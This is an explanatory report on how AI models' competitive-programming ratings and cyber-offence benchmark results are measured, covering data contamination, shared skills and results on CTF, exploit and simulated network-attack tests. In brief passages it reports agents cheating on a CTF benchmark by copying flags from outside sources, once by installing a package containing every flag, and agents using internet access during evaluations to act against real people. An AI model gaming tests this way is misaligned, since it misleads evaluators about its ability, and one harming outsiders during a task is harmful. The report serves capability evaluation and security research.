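Material created after a model's training cut-off can still contain answers the model has seen. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories created after three models' reported cut-offs and found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of them, because new projects reuse older code. The share is probably lower for contest problems, since organisers try to make them original.

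A cut-off date does not fully guarantee that a model has not seen later problems. Developers usually give the date only to the nearest month, and later training can add newer material. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a little data from after its cut-off. The version of o3 that attempted the 2024 olympiad problems was newer than the one rated 2,724 and had more recent training data, so OpenAI had to check again that the test came after the cut-off. DeepSeek released V4-Pro five months after the last contest used for its rating, and all of those contests are sure to be new to the model only if its training data ended before May 2025.

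Frequent updates also leave few contests held after a model's cut-off. DeepSeek's 14 Div. 1 contests cover about seven months, or two a month. At that rate, a developer that tests a model three months after its cut-off would have about six contests to use. If ratings have a standard deviation of 400 points across contests, the average of six has a standard error of 163. Adding older contests would reduce this error but make the rating less trustworthy, because the model may have seen the answers.

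If the model can search the web during the test, using problems published after its training cut-off doesn't keep it from seeing the answers. Entering the model in a live contest avoids this as long as nobody has posted the answers. But live contests are short (the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final had only five problems), and other developers can't repeat the test under the same conditions once the solutions are public. Even in a live contest, the model may have already seen closely related problems or benefited from practice on other contest problems.

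### Write-ups, databases and patches

Answers to security problems are published too. CTF players post write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge, public databases list known vulnerabilities, and the patch for a flaw shows where it was. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes researchers who train agents on CTF write-ups. It warns that if the training and test challenges come from the same competitions, better scores may reflect familiarity with the format.

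In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested AI agents on 180 old CTF challenges and in five live competitions. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges but only 6.3% of the live ones, which may have been harder. The researchers therefore repeated the old challenges, this time telling the agents not to use anything they knew about them from training. Two models' combined total fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the instruction may have made the models more hesitant, so neither comparison reliably measures how much contamination raised the scores.

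Web search had a clearer effect, raising one agent's success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of these, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, once by installing a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark. Looking up an answer inflates the score in the same way as contamination, but it is a separate problem because the answer need not have been in the training data.

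In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined how six recent models obtained 1,056 flags on four benchmarks. Only 62–87% of the flags on each benchmark came after a demonstrated exploit, with the lowest share on Cybench, a widely used set of 40 professional-level challenges. But reviewers confirmed only nine cases in which a model recalled a flag from training.

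This is reassuring about memorised flags but not about memorised methods, because a model that remembers a write-up and carries out its steps would still count as having demonstrated the exploit. The shortcuts also affect comparisons between models. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a demonstrated exploit, every model's score fell by 17–23%, and the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.60.

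CyberGym and CVE-Bench, two other security benchmarks, use real flaws that were already public. In CyberGym, a model gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must write a proof of concept. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *CyberGym*, compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after the models' knowledge cut-offs.

| Model | Before cut-off | After cut-off |
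|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But with so few new flaws, the test could easily miss a large effect. Even if GPT-4.1's success rate had halved, to seven out of 142, the drop would not have been significant. GPT-4.1 also wrote the descriptions by rewording developers' notes, and Zhang and colleagues found that rewording can hide a drop.

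Wang, Shi and colleagues also cite the low success rates as a sign that models had not memorised the answers. That argument no longer works, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has scored 88.1%. Researchers also cannot repeat the comparison on the newest models, because the latest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, before those models' cut-offs. Zhang and Stadie give GPT-5.4's cut-off as August 2025, for example.

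Tests on operating-system kernels have similar limits. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compares 58 Linux flaws from before a model's cut-off with 42 from after it and concludes that the date made no difference. However, the agent worked from the patches, which already reveal much of what it might have learned in training. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a test that changes the target on every run, so a model can't just replay a published exploit. The model may still have learned where the flaw is, and only three of the flaws were published after the models' cut-offs.

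One result from CyberGym comes closer to measuring a gap between known and unknown flaws. Without a description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and five of the 142 from after its cut-off, which is also 3.5%. With only five successes, though, its true rate on the new flaws could be from about 1% to 8%. Searching current software for flaws that nobody has reported rules out a memorised answer, as a live contest does. But nobody knows how many such flaws there are, so the number found can't be turned into a success rate.

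### Which way the comparison shifts

If contamination raised every model's score by the same amount, it would not affect the correlation between contest ratings and security scores. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same overlap with the training data helps some models more than others, though it doesn't always change their ranking. The effect on the correlation depends on how much the inflation varies between models and whether it affects one score or both.

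Suppose models' true contest ratings have a standard deviation of 300 points, and contamination adds an amount that varies with a standard deviation of 200 and is unrelated to skill. If the security scores are clean, a true correlation of 0.80 will appear as

0.80 × 300 / √(300² + 200²) = 0.67.

Contamination in one score therefore hides part of a real relationship. Now suppose that the two skills are completely unrelated, but that the models that have read the most contest solutions have also read the most security write-ups. If contamination makes up the same share of the variation in both scores and rises exactly in step, the correlation will be

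200² / (300² + 200²) = 0.31,

although the true figure is zero.

A false correlation is the greater danger when a comparison covers several years and uses fixed tests, because newer models could have read more of both the contest and security archives. Testing each model on new contests removes most of this risk on the contest side. The remaining contamination is then mainly in the security scores, where it is more likely to hide a relationship than to create one. When developers report a Codeforces rating from recent contests next to a score on old CTF challenges, the rating is therefore less likely to be inflated by contamination.

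Recall is also more useful in cybersecurity than in competitive programming. The solution to an old Codeforces problem has little use outside contests, but an attacker can exploit an old vulnerability because many systems remain unpatched for some time after a fix is released. Knowing old vulnerabilities can also help uncover new flaws. In the CyberGym tests, inputs that models wrote for old flaws revealed 18 incomplete patches.

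A security score inflated by recall overstates a model's ability to discover new flaws, but it may still fairly measure the threat the model poses to unpatched systems. Even then, the model may add little when a working exploit is already public, since an attacker could find it with a search engine.

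## Which skills do contests and hacking share?

A model can't recall a flaw that nobody has reported or the solution to a brand-new contest problem, so it has to work them out. Comparing one task of each kind shows how much of that work is the same.

### A shortest route and a broken image file

In the earlier contest example, a program must find the shortest route within two seconds, given up to 200,000 roads between towns. A trained contestant recognises this as a textbook problem, chooses a method that always extends the shortest route found so far, estimates that it needs a few million steps, and writes perhaps 50 lines of code. Harder problems can look just as simple, but no textbook method fits until the contestant notices a fact that simplifies them.

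The security task is to reproduce a known flaw, as in *CyberGym*, which Wang, Shi and colleagues built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. Suppose a large library lacks a size check, as in the earlier image example. The model has to find the function that copies the picture into memory, then work backwards to see which kinds of file reach it and which checks they must pass. Then it has to build a file with false dimensions that still passes those checks.

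| | Contest problem | Reproducing a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who states the goal | The organisers, in full | The benchmark's creators, who describe the fault but not how to reach it |
| Code to read | None | Often many thousands of lines, most of them irrelevant |
| What counts as success | The right output on every hidden test, within the time and memory limits | A file that triggers the fault in the old version but not in the patched one |
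| How soon failure shows | Usually within minutes | Within seconds, but often with no hint of what was wrong with the file |
| Tools | A compiler and the contestant's own tests | Also code search, a debugger and software that detects bad memory access |
| Knowledge | Algorithms and mathematics | File formats, how programs use memory, how this project is organised |
| How long it lasts | Minutes to a few hours | Anything from minutes to days |
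| Whether anyone resists | No, apart from rivals' "hacks" | No, because the model works on a private copy |

Security work is probably most like a programming contest when someone else has already found the flaw and a program can check the result.

### The work they have in common

Contests and hacking both require exact reasoning about what a program does, especially at the limits of what it can handle. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which can count up to 4,294,967,295 before starting again from zero. If a picture's size is listed as 70,000 by 70,000 pixels, it has 4.9 billion pixels, but a program that does the multiplication in 32 bits gets 605,032,704 and sets aside far too little memory. A contestant who multiplies two numbers of this size can make the same mistake and get a wrong answer. Regular contestants learn to check the largest values the problem statement allows,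 and the same habit helps when looking for security flaws.

Contests and hacking also both require constructing an input that meets a list of conditions. The image file needs false dimensions, but it also needs the right opening bytes, a supported colour format and perhaps a correct checksum. In "constructive" contest problems, contestants must produce any object that satisfies a set of conditions, such as an arrangement of numbers in which no two neighbours share a factor. The conditions in the image library are usually simpler, but the model has to find them in the code.

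Contestants also write programs to check other programs, much as o3 tested its fast solutions against slow but reliable ones. Security researchers use a similar technique called fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to the target and checks whether it crashes. They seldom have a second program known to be correct, so they usually rely on crashes to reveal errors.

Cryptography shares the most mathematics with contests. Of the 584 problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, 77 involve number theory, which is also the basis of many cryptography challenges in CTFs. Contestants also attack a simple form of hashing. To compare long strings quickly, some programs reduce each one to a number, its hash, and treat two strings as equal if their hashes match. If there are a billion possible hashes, a set of about 37,000 random strings has an even chance of containing two different strings with the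 same hash. An input containing that pair can make the program give a wrong answer.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that uses this method against contest programs. For some hashes it instead uses lattice reduction, a technique that cryptographers also use against flawed ciphers. About 0.4% of the programs it attacked were vulnerable in this way, and it broke all of those. The random method doesn't work on the hashes that protect real systems, because an even chance of a match with a 256-bit hash would take roughly 4 × 10^38 strings.

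### Breaking another contestant's program

A successful Codeforces "hack" can exploit a simple mistake. Suppose contestants must find the fewest coins that make up a given amount, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. One contestant's program always takes the largest coin that fits. It gives the right answer for every amount up to 5, but for 6 it returns 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses only two coins. To find this input, a rival has to read the program, identify the assumption behind it, and look for a case where that assumption fails.

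*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned hacking into a benchmark called REFUTE, which contains 324 wrong programs that contestants had submitted to Codeforces for problems rated from 1,200 to 3,500. For each one, a model receives the problem and the wrong program, and writes code that generates an input meant to make the program fail. Because code generates the input, it can be far too large to type out. The benchmark then runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the answers.

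The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, even when it could run code and see the results. Its contest rating implied it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. This gap exaggerates the difference in skill, because Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose programs that were hard to break. The 48% is also an estimate based on a published rating, so it depends on the budget used to achieve that rating.

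Sinha and colleagues also gave the models a correct solution alongside the wrong one, but the models still found few counterexamples. Being unable to solve the problem therefore does not fully explain their difficulty. The models rarely tried randomised searches, and most did worse when told to use them, but these searches broke another 6% of the programs that earlier attempts had not broken.

### What reading the code adds

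A model can sometimes break a program without understanding its mistake, by submitting a good general test. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write general tests and how well they target a particular program's mistake, using 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong programs. In the first task, models saw only the problem and wrote tests meant to catch as many wrong programs as possible. In the second, they saw one wrong program and wrote a single input to break it. Two human experts, rated 2,080 and 2,237, did both tasks for 20 of the problems.

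| | Caught by one general test | Broken after reading the program |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 36.5% |

The human experts scored 37 points higher on the second task than on the first, while 16 of the 19 models scored lower. The models' lower scores don't show that reading the code hurt them, because the second task used a selected subset of the wrong programs, which may have been harder to break. But the experts could evidently use the code to find its weak point, which the models mostly could not do. Finding that weak point is the part of the task that most resembles vulnerability discovery.

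A model can compensate for much of this weakness by writing enough general tests. Twenty tests by Qwen3-32B caught 95.7% of the wrong programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AetherCode*, a benchmark built from major programming competitions. Tests from an automated system, with some human correction, caught 89.9% of the wrong solutions they had collected. To catch the rest, they recruited 67 experienced contestants to write inputs aimed at particular mistakes. Security teams similarly use fuzzing to find common errors and careful reading to find the ones that random inputs rarely reach.

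### Newer models are better at hacks

*CodeHacker* reports how well newer models break wrong programs that passed an earlier benchmark's weaker tests. The models work within a system that lets them run the target program on small inputs, calculate worst cases and revise failed attempts. The table compares how often several models solved problems with how often they broke wrong programs.

| Model | Problems solved | Wrong programs broken |
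|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 10.0% |

The 64.8% can't be compared directly with o3-mini's 9% because the two tests use different programs and harnesses. Qwen3-32B took both tests, so it allows a better comparison. With reasoning on, it broke 23.6% of the programs in this test and 43.8% in Yang and colleagues' test, even though it had more help in this one. The programs in this test were therefore probably harder, which makes DeepSeek V3.2's result a real advance on the models of early 2025.

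Across the five rows, the two abilities rise together, with a correlation of about 0.93, which fits either a single skill or a general ability behind both. (Five rows are very few, and two of them are the same model.)

The second and third rows are harder to explain with a single skill. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved nearly the same share of problems, but GPT-5-Mini broke far more programs. Even if each had attacked only 200 programs, luck would rarely produce a gap of 16 percentage points. So two models with similar solving scores can differ widely at breaking programs, even when the programs are short, come from the same contests, and have a full statement of what they should do. Security tasks are less similar to solving contest problems, so there is less reason to expect a solving score to predict performance on them.

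Turning off reasoning also lowered the hacking score more than the problem-solving score. Without it, DeepSeek V3.2 solved about a quarter fewer problems but broke 63% fewer programs. Shi and colleagues conclude that hacking is a reasoning task, because a model has to derive an input that meets several conditions at once and can't simply remember one. Their tests of the system's parts suggest that persistence matters too. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% when it couldn't revise failed inputs, but only to 49.9% without the component that analyses the target's code.

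Finding mistakes isn't always harder than avoiding them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own mathematical proofs. Measured against human annotations, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model can judge a step correctly by guessing, while a hack requires an input that breaks the program. Similarly, a security researcher can suspect that a function is unsafe without being able to produce a proof of concept.

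### How a contest hack differs from a real one

In all these benchmarks, the model is told that the program it is attacking is wrong. Codeforces contestants and people searching for vulnerabilities don't know that, so they must also decide when a program is probably sound and not worth reading further. A model that always claims there is a flaw would do well on REFUTE but would waste the time of real software maintainers with false reports.

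The ban on inputs outside the problem's limits also matters. *Solvita* (2026) describes a contest-solving system with a "Hacker" agent that attacks the system's own draft solutions. The agent's instructions use security language, with "vulnerability" reports and targeted attacks, but they require every generated input to be valid. This makes sense for catching errors before submission, but it excludes inputs like the image file with false dimensions.

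Before attacking anyone's solution, *CodeHacker* tests the program that checks inputs by sending it illegal ones, such as a list longer than the maximum length. It also tests the program that grades answers by sending it wrong answers that look right. If either program accepts something it should reject, the system repairs that program. These tests are meant to make the benchmark reliable, but they are closer to security work than attacking solutions is, because attackers often need to get a forbidden input past a check.

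The final difference is that a contest hack succeeds as soon as the program gives a wrong answer, crashes or runs too slowly. An attacker who wants to run commands still has to develop an exploit after causing a crash.

### Which problems models found hard in 2025

If only some contest skills carry over to hacking, it matters which ones a model's rating reflects. In June 2025, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues sorted the problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* into three groups, using labels from former olympiad medallists. Knowledge-heavy problems need a known technique and careful coding, logic-heavy problems need a long derivation, and observation-heavy problems need an insight, after which the code is often short.

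Models did best on the first two groups. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the strongest model tested, had an overall rating of 2,116 but performed above Grandmaster level in combinatorics, dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller cases) and segment trees (a standard way of organising data). Most models fell below 1,500 on game theory, constructive problems and several other observation-heavy types. Human contestants were more consistent across types.

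The problems that most resemble security work are constructive problems and several other types on which models do poorly. Problems with many separate cases require attention to boundaries, and Zheng and colleagues found that missed edge cases were a prominent cause of failure. In interactive problems, the program must uncover hidden information by sending queries to the judge, a little like an attacker probing a system whose code they can't see. o4-mini-high's rating on interactive problems was only about 1,500. A model could therefore earn a good overall rating from segment trees and dynamic programming, which help little with finding flaws, while doing poorly on the types more relevant to security.

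The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also had 45 more submissions that failed even the examples printed in the problem statement. Unlike the humans, o3-mini couldn't run its code before submitting it. Contests and hacking share the skill of running a program and learning from the result, which tests without tools don't measure.

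None of the models solved any problem rated above 3,000 in a single attempt. However, o3 had already solved three problems rated 3,000 or more in OpenAI's simulation, where it had over a thousand samples to choose from.

### What has changed since then

Overall scores are now much higher. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a *LiveCodeBench Pro* rating of 2,887 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI systems have since outscored the best humans at the 2026 informatics olympiad and the AtCoder finals. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.5% on the original LiveCodeBench, an easier set of problems, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*.

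Many old problems no longer separate the best models, so researchers have started to make them harder. *BenchEvolver* (2026) classed 57 of 80 hard LiveCodeBench problems as saturated and describes a system that turns such problems into more difficult ones. On a set of 91 problems, made up of new versions and hard originals, GPT-5.5 solved 62.6% in one attempt and DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 27.5%. The scores are low partly because the problems were chosen to be difficult for models. Still, V4-Pro's reported contest rating of 3,206 would put it in the top tier of humans, so even a rating that high doesn't guarantee success on unusually difficult problems.

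It is less clear whether models are still weak on particular types of problem. Nvidia's researchers reported in December 2025 that their models did well on problems that used standard techniques but struggled when they had to explore small cases and form a hypothesis. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, from March 2026, still lists constructive, interactive and hypothesis-driven problems as weaknesses, although its model placed highly in some Div. 1 rounds. That model has 30 billion parameters, and the largest systems may no longer have these weaknesses. Overall scores don't show whether they do, because a model can gain hundreds of points by improving on the types it was already good at.

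Contests reject correct programs that run too slowly, so they can also undervalue a skill that security work needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that about half of the Claude models' failures in *AetherCode* were programs that ran too slowly. On hard problems, these models tended to write correct but inefficient solutions. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) reports the same tendency in the plans that Claude models wrote before coding, whereas most other models' faulty plans used the wrong algorithm. A program that takes ten minutes fails a contest with a two-second limit, but it may be good enough for a calculation that an attacker needs only once.

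### What contests leave out

Even a model that was strong on every type of contest problem would lack much of what hacking requires, most obviously skill at reading large programs. The target of a contest hack is one short file by one author, and Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that the format of Codeforces rounds leaves little room for large programs. In real software, the programmers of two different parts may each assume that the other part checks a file's dimensions. Each part can look correct alone, so finding the flaw requires knowing which of the project's many functions to read together.

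Contests also require little knowledge of memory layout and operating systems. If a contestant's program writes past the end of a list, the judge may report a runtime error, which the contestant can fix by correcting the index or lengthening the list. To exploit the same error, an attacker has to know what was stored next to the list, whether the program will use the altered data, and what protections the operating system adds. A contestant could reach a rating of 3,000 without learning any of this.

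Some attacks involve no programming error. An organisation may leave an administration page open to the internet with its default password, or give an ordinary employee's account access to every server. An attacker exploits these mistakes by knowing how people set up computers and where they tend to keep passwords, which contests don't test.

Choosing a target has only a weak counterpart in contests. Human contestants decide which problem to try next and when to give up on it, and a bad choice can ruin a round. But they know that every problem has a solution, and the points each problem is worth at the start suggest how hard it is. A model that works on all the problems in parallel doesn't have to choose. An attacker may have hundreds of programs to consider, with no assurance that any particular one contains a usable flaw.

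The last difference is in recovering from dead ends. In a contest, a developer can discard a bad sample and let the model start again, because one sample doesn't affect the next. Each step of a long attack depends on earlier ones. A model may spend hours on a password before finding that it belongs to an abandoned server, and then has to work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold. It may also have changed the system, for example by crashing a service it needs later, and starting a new sample won't undo that.

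## What do security tests and real discoveries show?

Researchers have built tests for many of the skills that contests leave out, but each test covers only part of an attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on about 15 of these tests. The table lists some of the main ones, plus BountyBench and FrontierCyber, which Epoch AI did not include.

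| Test | What the model has to do | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve challenges from past CTF competitions | 40 challenges | Retrieving the flag |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 1,507 flaws | A crash that the patched version doesn't suffer |
| CVE-Bench | Attack web applications with known flaws | 40 applications | Any one of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to files |
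| BountyBench | Detect, exploit or patch flaws that earned someone a reward | 40 rewards, 25 systems | A separate pass or fail for each task |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 41 flaws | Up to 16 points, depending on how much control the model gains |
| ExploitGym | Turn a crash into a working exploit | 898 flaws | Running the attacker's own code |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network | 32 steps | The number of steps completed |
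| FrontierCyber | Reach a set goal on a real system | 226 challenges | Retrieving a hidden value |

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In early 2025, o3-mini led Princeton HAL's *Cybench* leaderboard with 25%. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about 82% of the challenges Anthropic used, with one attempt at each, according to Peters, a researcher who measures cyber time horizons. Epoch AI considers Cybench to have been essentially saturated since Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. On a saturated test, the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores don't show which is better.

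Live competitions offer new challenges and human opponents. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven that Claude entered in 2025, with very uneven results. In picoCTF, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams, in the top 3% overall and the top 5% of teams that solved at least one challenge. It solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which attract some of the best security experts.

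At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. A ranking taken after an hour would have mostly reflected its speed on the easier challenges. Speed also mattered in a Hack The Box competition, where Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges and came 30th of 161. The researcher running it started it 32 minutes late, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

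In two of the seven events, students defended networks against human attackers. Claude came tenth of 28 teams in one and sixth of nine in the other, though the attackers went easier on it in the first and it had fewer devices to protect in the second. It could never get onto one server because every login played an animation of an aquarium, which filled the model's limited working memory and made it lose track of its task. Real computers produce far more irrelevant output like this than most CTF challenges do.

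CTFs can still show how quickly AI has changed what people without security training can do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier experiment in which people with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, which lets a model run programs by itself, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person only had to step in when programs hung. However, one model saved time by building on what another had already done to the target, so not every run started from a clean system.

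### Flaws that someone else has found

CyberGym is also close to saturation. Epoch AI found that about 5% of its vulnerability descriptions are too vague, so the highest realistic score is about 95%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has already reached 88.1%. In some of the remaining failures, the model may have crashed the program through a different flaw from the one described. Such a crash gets no credit, although an attacker might find that flaw just as useful. Anthropic reports that leading models can crash at least 95% of the programs when any flaw counts.

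OpenAI uses 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 web applications and withholds both the source code and the description of the flaw, so the model has to find a flaw to exploit. Peters reports that GPT-5 succeeded on 40% of them in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 80% three months later. This version tests some vulnerability discovery, but every application is known to have a flaw.

BountyBench is named after bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. It is the only test in the table that also checks whether a model can repair a flaw. The published results are too incomplete to rank models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* lists ten combinations of model and harness but has only 28% of the possible results. Seven of the ten have a perfect average, including one that uses the old open model Llama 4 Maverick, while Claude Code has 91%. The averages cover different tasks, and some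 may be based on only one or two.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model the flaw and test only whether it can develop an exploit. In ExploitBench, a model gets partial credit for intermediate steps, such as reading any part of the program's memory. To get full marks, the model must run its own code with the usual protections switched on. That code is still confined to the browser's sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage, and the model would need another flaw to get out.

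Each ExploitGym task starts from an input that triggers a flaw. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). No model could score 100%, because some of the flaws don't allow an attacker to run code at all. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that an estimated 60–70% of the flaws do allow this when standard protections are off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%.

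When Epoch AI published its analysis in June 2026, neither test was saturated. But David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that Armadin had found public benchmarks useless by the end of 2025. Armadin has an interest in saying this because it sells a more realistic kind of testing, but the scores on Cybench and CyberGym support the complaint as it applies to older tests.

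### Attacks on whole networks

A model that can write an exploit may still fail to carry out a long attack. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model begins with access to the network and has to work its way through it. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (An earlier estimate was 14 hours.)

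Counting steps can exaggerate a model's progress because the later steps tend to take longer. The best run in AISI's tests up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those 22 would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%).

AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts that spring, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, in three of ten attempts. That range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and earlier models had averaged fewer than two steps.

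AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. That model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

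Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate on this network of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. They give much less information about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. A setup error also gave the model a head start, nobody was watching the network, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously. It responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and wants organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

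The main reason for caution is that AISI's ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could freely try one password after another. As described earlier, an active defender reduced attackers' success in another simulated network. Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on token budgets, tests evasion separately, including whether a model can avoid detection by security software. So far, models have not become better at evasion as they have become better at exploitation. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded in 51–56% of evasion attempts, while scoring 85–100% on short tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research and exploitation.

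Changes in testing conditions can also affect comparisons over time. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest tests after agents used that access to act against real people, then resumed them with tighter controls. A model tested under these controls may do worse on some tasks only because it can look up less.

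### Real systems without planted flaws

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests AI models on phones, databases, browsers and other systems that people actually run. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the model's starting position. For example, a model might control an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and have to obtain a file that the app should not be able to read. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but others use up-to-date systems, where nobody can be sure that a solution exists.

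Irregular places markers in the system to detect partial progress. For example, a phone might have an app whose unique name a browser can't legitimately learn. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches its goal.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular predicted the difficulty of each challenge before the tests.

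| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Codeforces can base a problem's rating on the results of thousands of people, but no comparable group has attempted these challenges. Irregular adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing how models solve the challenges.

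The test also changes over time, much as a rating pool does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the same model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, but in the later comparison it solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The score could have risen without any improvement in the model, because Irregular may have added easier challenges or used a better harness, or some of the flaws may have become public. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test at the same time.

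### How fast the time horizon is growing

AISI and Lyptus Research have both estimated how fast the cyber time horizon doubles. The last column converts the doubling times into growth per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
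| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder. Its recent estimate of the doubling time is fairly close to AISI's, although they used different tasks and success rates (50% for Lyptus and 80% for AISI). AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work, so time horizons are growing rapidly outside security too.

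The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put it at about an hour in March 2025, based on a Hack The Box competition with about 4,000 human teams that solved at least one challenge. The hour is the time a typical CTF player needs, and several teams had competed to get the most out of the AI. In June 2025, Peters put the horizon at six minutes, after giving each model one attempt and relying heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take. Even at AISI's faster rate, a tenfold increase would take more than 15 months, so two horizons from different studies can't show a trend.

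AISI's trend is based on few models and few long tasks. Its suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them. Human experts did just over a third of all the tasks under timed conditions, and the remaining times are estimates. Leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so none of them has much effect on it, but this check doesn't show how much the choice of tasks matters.

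To find a model's 80% horizon, AISI needs the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, even with the low token cap, so a horizon of 13 hours would fit its results as well as one of 50 hours. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether growth had sped up permanently.

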